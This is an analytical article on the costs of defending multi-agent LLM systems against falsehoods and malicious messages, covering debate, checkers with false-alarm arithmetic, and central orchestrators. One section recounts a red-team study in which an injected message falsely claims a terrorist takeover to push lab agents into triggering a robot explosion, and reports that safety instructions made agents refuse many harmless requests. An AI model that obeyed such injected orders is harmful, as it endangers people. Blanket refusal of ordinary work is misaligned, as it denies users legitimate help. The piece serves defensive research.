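The token figures come from the 2026 study by Becker and colleagues. Debate used roughly ten times as many tokens as majority voting, in which the same model answered each question three times independently and the majority answer won.

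When none of the agents had read a false passage, the extra computation brought almost no benefit. Debate and majority voting showed no clear difference in accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons. When one of the three agents had read a false passage, debate was never significantly more accurate than majority voting, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate when the debaters voted on the answer.

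Debate helped two of the three models when most or all of the agents had read the falsehood. With voting, it was up to 24 points more accurate than the method that used fewer tokens. The third model, Llama 3.3, improved only in some tests. The extra tokens are therefore most likely to improve accuracy when a falsehood has already reached most of the group, but the people running the system may have no way of knowing when that has happened.

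Becker and colleagues also tested a verifier, which read each debate once before the vote and judged doubtful claims from its own knowledge. It added only one call to each debate but never raised accuracy. Their one-sentence warning that the context might be unreliable added no calls and often helped.

### What happens to the false alarms

Suppose the agents send 1,000 messages, of which 20 are false. A checker catches 80 percent of the false messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct ones. It raises 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, and misses four false messages. It classifies 94.7 percent of all messages correctly, but only about a quarter of its alarms are right. A checker that never raised an alarm would classify 98 percent correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here.

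The results depend heavily on how common false messages are:

| False messages per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 49.9 | 3% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

The same checker can therefore look reliable in an experiment full of planted falsehoods and raise mostly false alarms in ordinary work.

The false alarm rate may also be higher than 5 percent. In its test on general questions, FacTool caught 80 percent of the false claims but wrongly rejected 26 of the 177 true ones, or about 15 percent. At those rates, the 1,000 messages would produce 16 correct alarms and 144 false ones.

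A person reviewing the flagged messages has 65 to read. At three minutes each, this takes three and a quarter hours, or about twelve minutes for every falsehood found. A perfect reviewer would release all 49 correct messages and block every flagged falsehood, so only the four falsehoods that the checker missed would get through. A reviewer who judged 90 percent of the flagged messages correctly would let through one or two more falsehoods and reject about five correct messages. After dozens of false alarms, a reviewer may also start approving messages without reading them carefully.

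A checker that rewrites flagged messages can introduce new errors. Suppose it corrects 75 percent of the false messages it flags but introduces falsehoods into 10 percent of the correct ones it flags. It fixes 12 false messages and creates about five. Including those it missed or failed to correct, about 13 false messages remain, down from 20.

More generally, let $c$ be the share of flagged false messages that the checker corrects, and $q$ the share of flagged correct messages that it makes false. Rewriting reduces the number of false messages only if

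$$16c>49q.$$

If the checker corrects 75 percent of the false messages, it does more harm than good once it introduces errors into more than about 24 percent of the correct ones. A corrective agent with outdated knowledge could easily make that many errors.

If the checker blocks the flagged messages, it stops 16 falsehoods but also 49 correct messages, about three for every falsehood. The damage depends on what the correct messages contain. Another agent might easily replace a lost greeting, but a missing charging time could leave the council without a workable timetable. Asking the senders to try again would recover some of the information, but it would take up to 65 extra turns and another round of checks.

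Isolating an agent after a single alarm would be much worse than flagging the message. If each correct message has a 5 percent chance of triggering a false alarm, and the false alarms are independent, an agent that sends 20 correct messages has a 64 percent chance of triggering at least one. A system that isolates agents should therefore require stronger evidence than one that only flags messages.

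A second checker could reduce the false alarms with little extra computation by reading only the 65 flagged messages. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes independent mistakes, about 13 correct alarms and two or three false ones remain. But the two checkers together miss about seven falsehoods, instead of the four missed by the first alone. If both rely on the same outdated source, the second may also confirm many of the first's false alarms.

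### Defences that make agents less cooperative

Some defences reduce task performance without blocking any messages, by making the agents suspicious of one another. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a simulated chemistry laboratory. The study concerns malicious instructions, not factual errors, and didn't test a separate checker.

The laboratory had seven agents with different jobs, including a project manager called Atlas and a robot engineer called Deng. The agents were supposed to find the best way to make certain porous crystals with microwaves. They could message one another and run code, including code that controlled a laboratory robot.

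After the agents had processed two messages, an attacker sent one of them an instruction designed to make the robot cause an explosion. In one example, the attacker claimed that terrorists had taken over the laboratory and that the agents urgently had to neutralise some chemicals. The agents passed the instruction on in their own words, so a filter that looked for the original text could have missed later versions.

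Peigné and colleagues tried four defences, which they applied to every agent. Two were general safety instructions. The passive version told agents to be wary of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to resist the spread of malicious instructions. The other two, which the researchers called vaccines, were false memories of handling a malicious request safely. In the passive vaccine the agent refused the request, and in the active one it also warned the other agents. The remembered requests, such as one to send the laboratory's microscope to a particular address, had nothing to do with explosions.

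The researchers ran 36 simulations for each combination of defence and model, using five OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier. In separate tests of cooperation, they gave agents harmless but unusual instructions and counted how often the agents followed them. The explosion counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Defence | Explosions in 180 simulations | Harmless unusual instructions followed |
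|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 23 | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 22 | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 30 | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 18 | 87.6% |

All four defences reduced the number of explosions and the spread of the malicious instructions. But the two safety instructions also made agents refuse many harmless requests, while the vaccines had almost no effect on cooperation. The active vaccine had the best average results for both protection and cooperation, so better protection didn't always reduce cooperation.

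With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both the passive instructions and the passive vaccine prevented every explosion in its 36 simulations. However, the model followed only 26.1 percent of the harmless requests with the instructions, compared with 91.7 percent with either the vaccine or no defence. The vaccine's concrete example may have helped the model recognise a malicious request, while the instructions' general warning may have led it to treat anything unusual as suspicious.

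Some defences failed with particular models, which the averages do not show. With GPT-3.5, the safety instructions increased the number of explosions from five to ten with the passive version and twelve with the active one. With GPT-4o mini, 18 simulations, half of the total, ended in an explosion both without a defence and with the passive vaccine. The active vaccine reduced that number to five. A developer would therefore need to retest a defence after changing the model.

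Following unusual requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent's willingness to follow them may not reflect how well it does its ordinary work. The results also don't show whether a vaccine would help against misinformation. The message about terrorists contained a false claim, but the researchers measured whether the agents carried out a dangerous order. The council's false 45 percent figure isn't a request, so an agent trained to notice suspicious requests might accept it.

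Judged only by the number of explosions, the instructions would have ranked above the passive vaccine, even though they would probably make it harder for the agents to work together.

### What central coordination costs

A central agent that reads the other agents' work before combining it can also act as a check. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured the costs and benefits of this arrangement in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and group structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six sets of tasks included financial analysis, web research, software repair and crafting objects in Minecraft.

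The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In a centralised group, an orchestrator divided up the task, cross-checked the other agents' work and combined the results. In an independent group, the agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In a decentralised group, the agents debated. A hybrid group had an orchestrator, and the other agents also sent some messages directly to each other.

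| Structure | Average turns | Extra turns compared with a single agent | Tasks completed | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The centralised groups took almost four times as many turns as a single agent but completed about the same share of tasks. They took 2.4 times as many turns as independent agents, and their completion rate was 9.3 percentage points higher.

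The error amplification figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The value of 17.2 for independent agents therefore doesn't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. According to the success rates in the table, independent groups failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and centralised groups 1.01 times as often. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the groups.

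The token figures are less reliable than the turn counts. Kim and colleagues state that every structure used the same total of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. They also report that centralised groups had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens as a single agent. Since centralised groups and single agents had almost the same success rate, these statements can't both be true if they count the same tokens.

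Centralised groups made fewer errors of some kinds. They left out necessary context in 8.3 percent of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 percent for the baseline. The improvement was smaller for numerical errors, such as accumulated rounding mistakes, which occurred at a rate of 18.3 percent, compared with 20.9 to 24.1 percent for the baseline. Kim and colleagues call this a 24 percent reduction, but that holds only for the top of the baseline range, and the reduction from the bottom is 12 percent.

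The orchestrator planned the work as well as checking it, so these results don't show how much a guardian agent would help by checking alone. The orchestrator's benefits also varied greatly between tasks. In financial analysis, centralised groups succeeded 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 34.9 percent for a single agent. Several agents could examine different parts of a company at once, and the orchestrator could combine what they found.

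In the Minecraft tasks, central coordination cut the success rate from 56.8 to 28.2 percent. A single agent could look up a recipe, arrange the materials and craft the object in three turns. The centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. Discussion among the agents used up effort they needed for the task. A checker could cause a similar problem if it shared a fixed budget with the agents it was checking.

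Adding a guardian to the conversation as a full participant would also create more discussion. Kim and colleagues fitted the average number of turns $T$ in a group of $n$ agents with the formula

$$T=2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}.$$

The formula gives about 36 turns for four agents and about 51 for five, so a fifth participant would increase the number of turns by around 40 percent. This is only a rough estimate because the formula averages over very different group structures. A checker that reads messages on a channel without joining the discussion should add fewer turns.

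The total cost, which the user pays, can keep growing even when the cost per agent falls. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, the number of tokens per agent was lowest in groups of about eight, but the total kept rising as the groups grew.

Money may also be better spent on the agents doing the work than on the one supervising them. In the web research task, Kim and colleagues combined strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies' models, centralised groups did better with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than with the reverse. An orchestrator has a different job from a guardian, but the council could test whether a better researcher would prevent more errors than an expensive checker.
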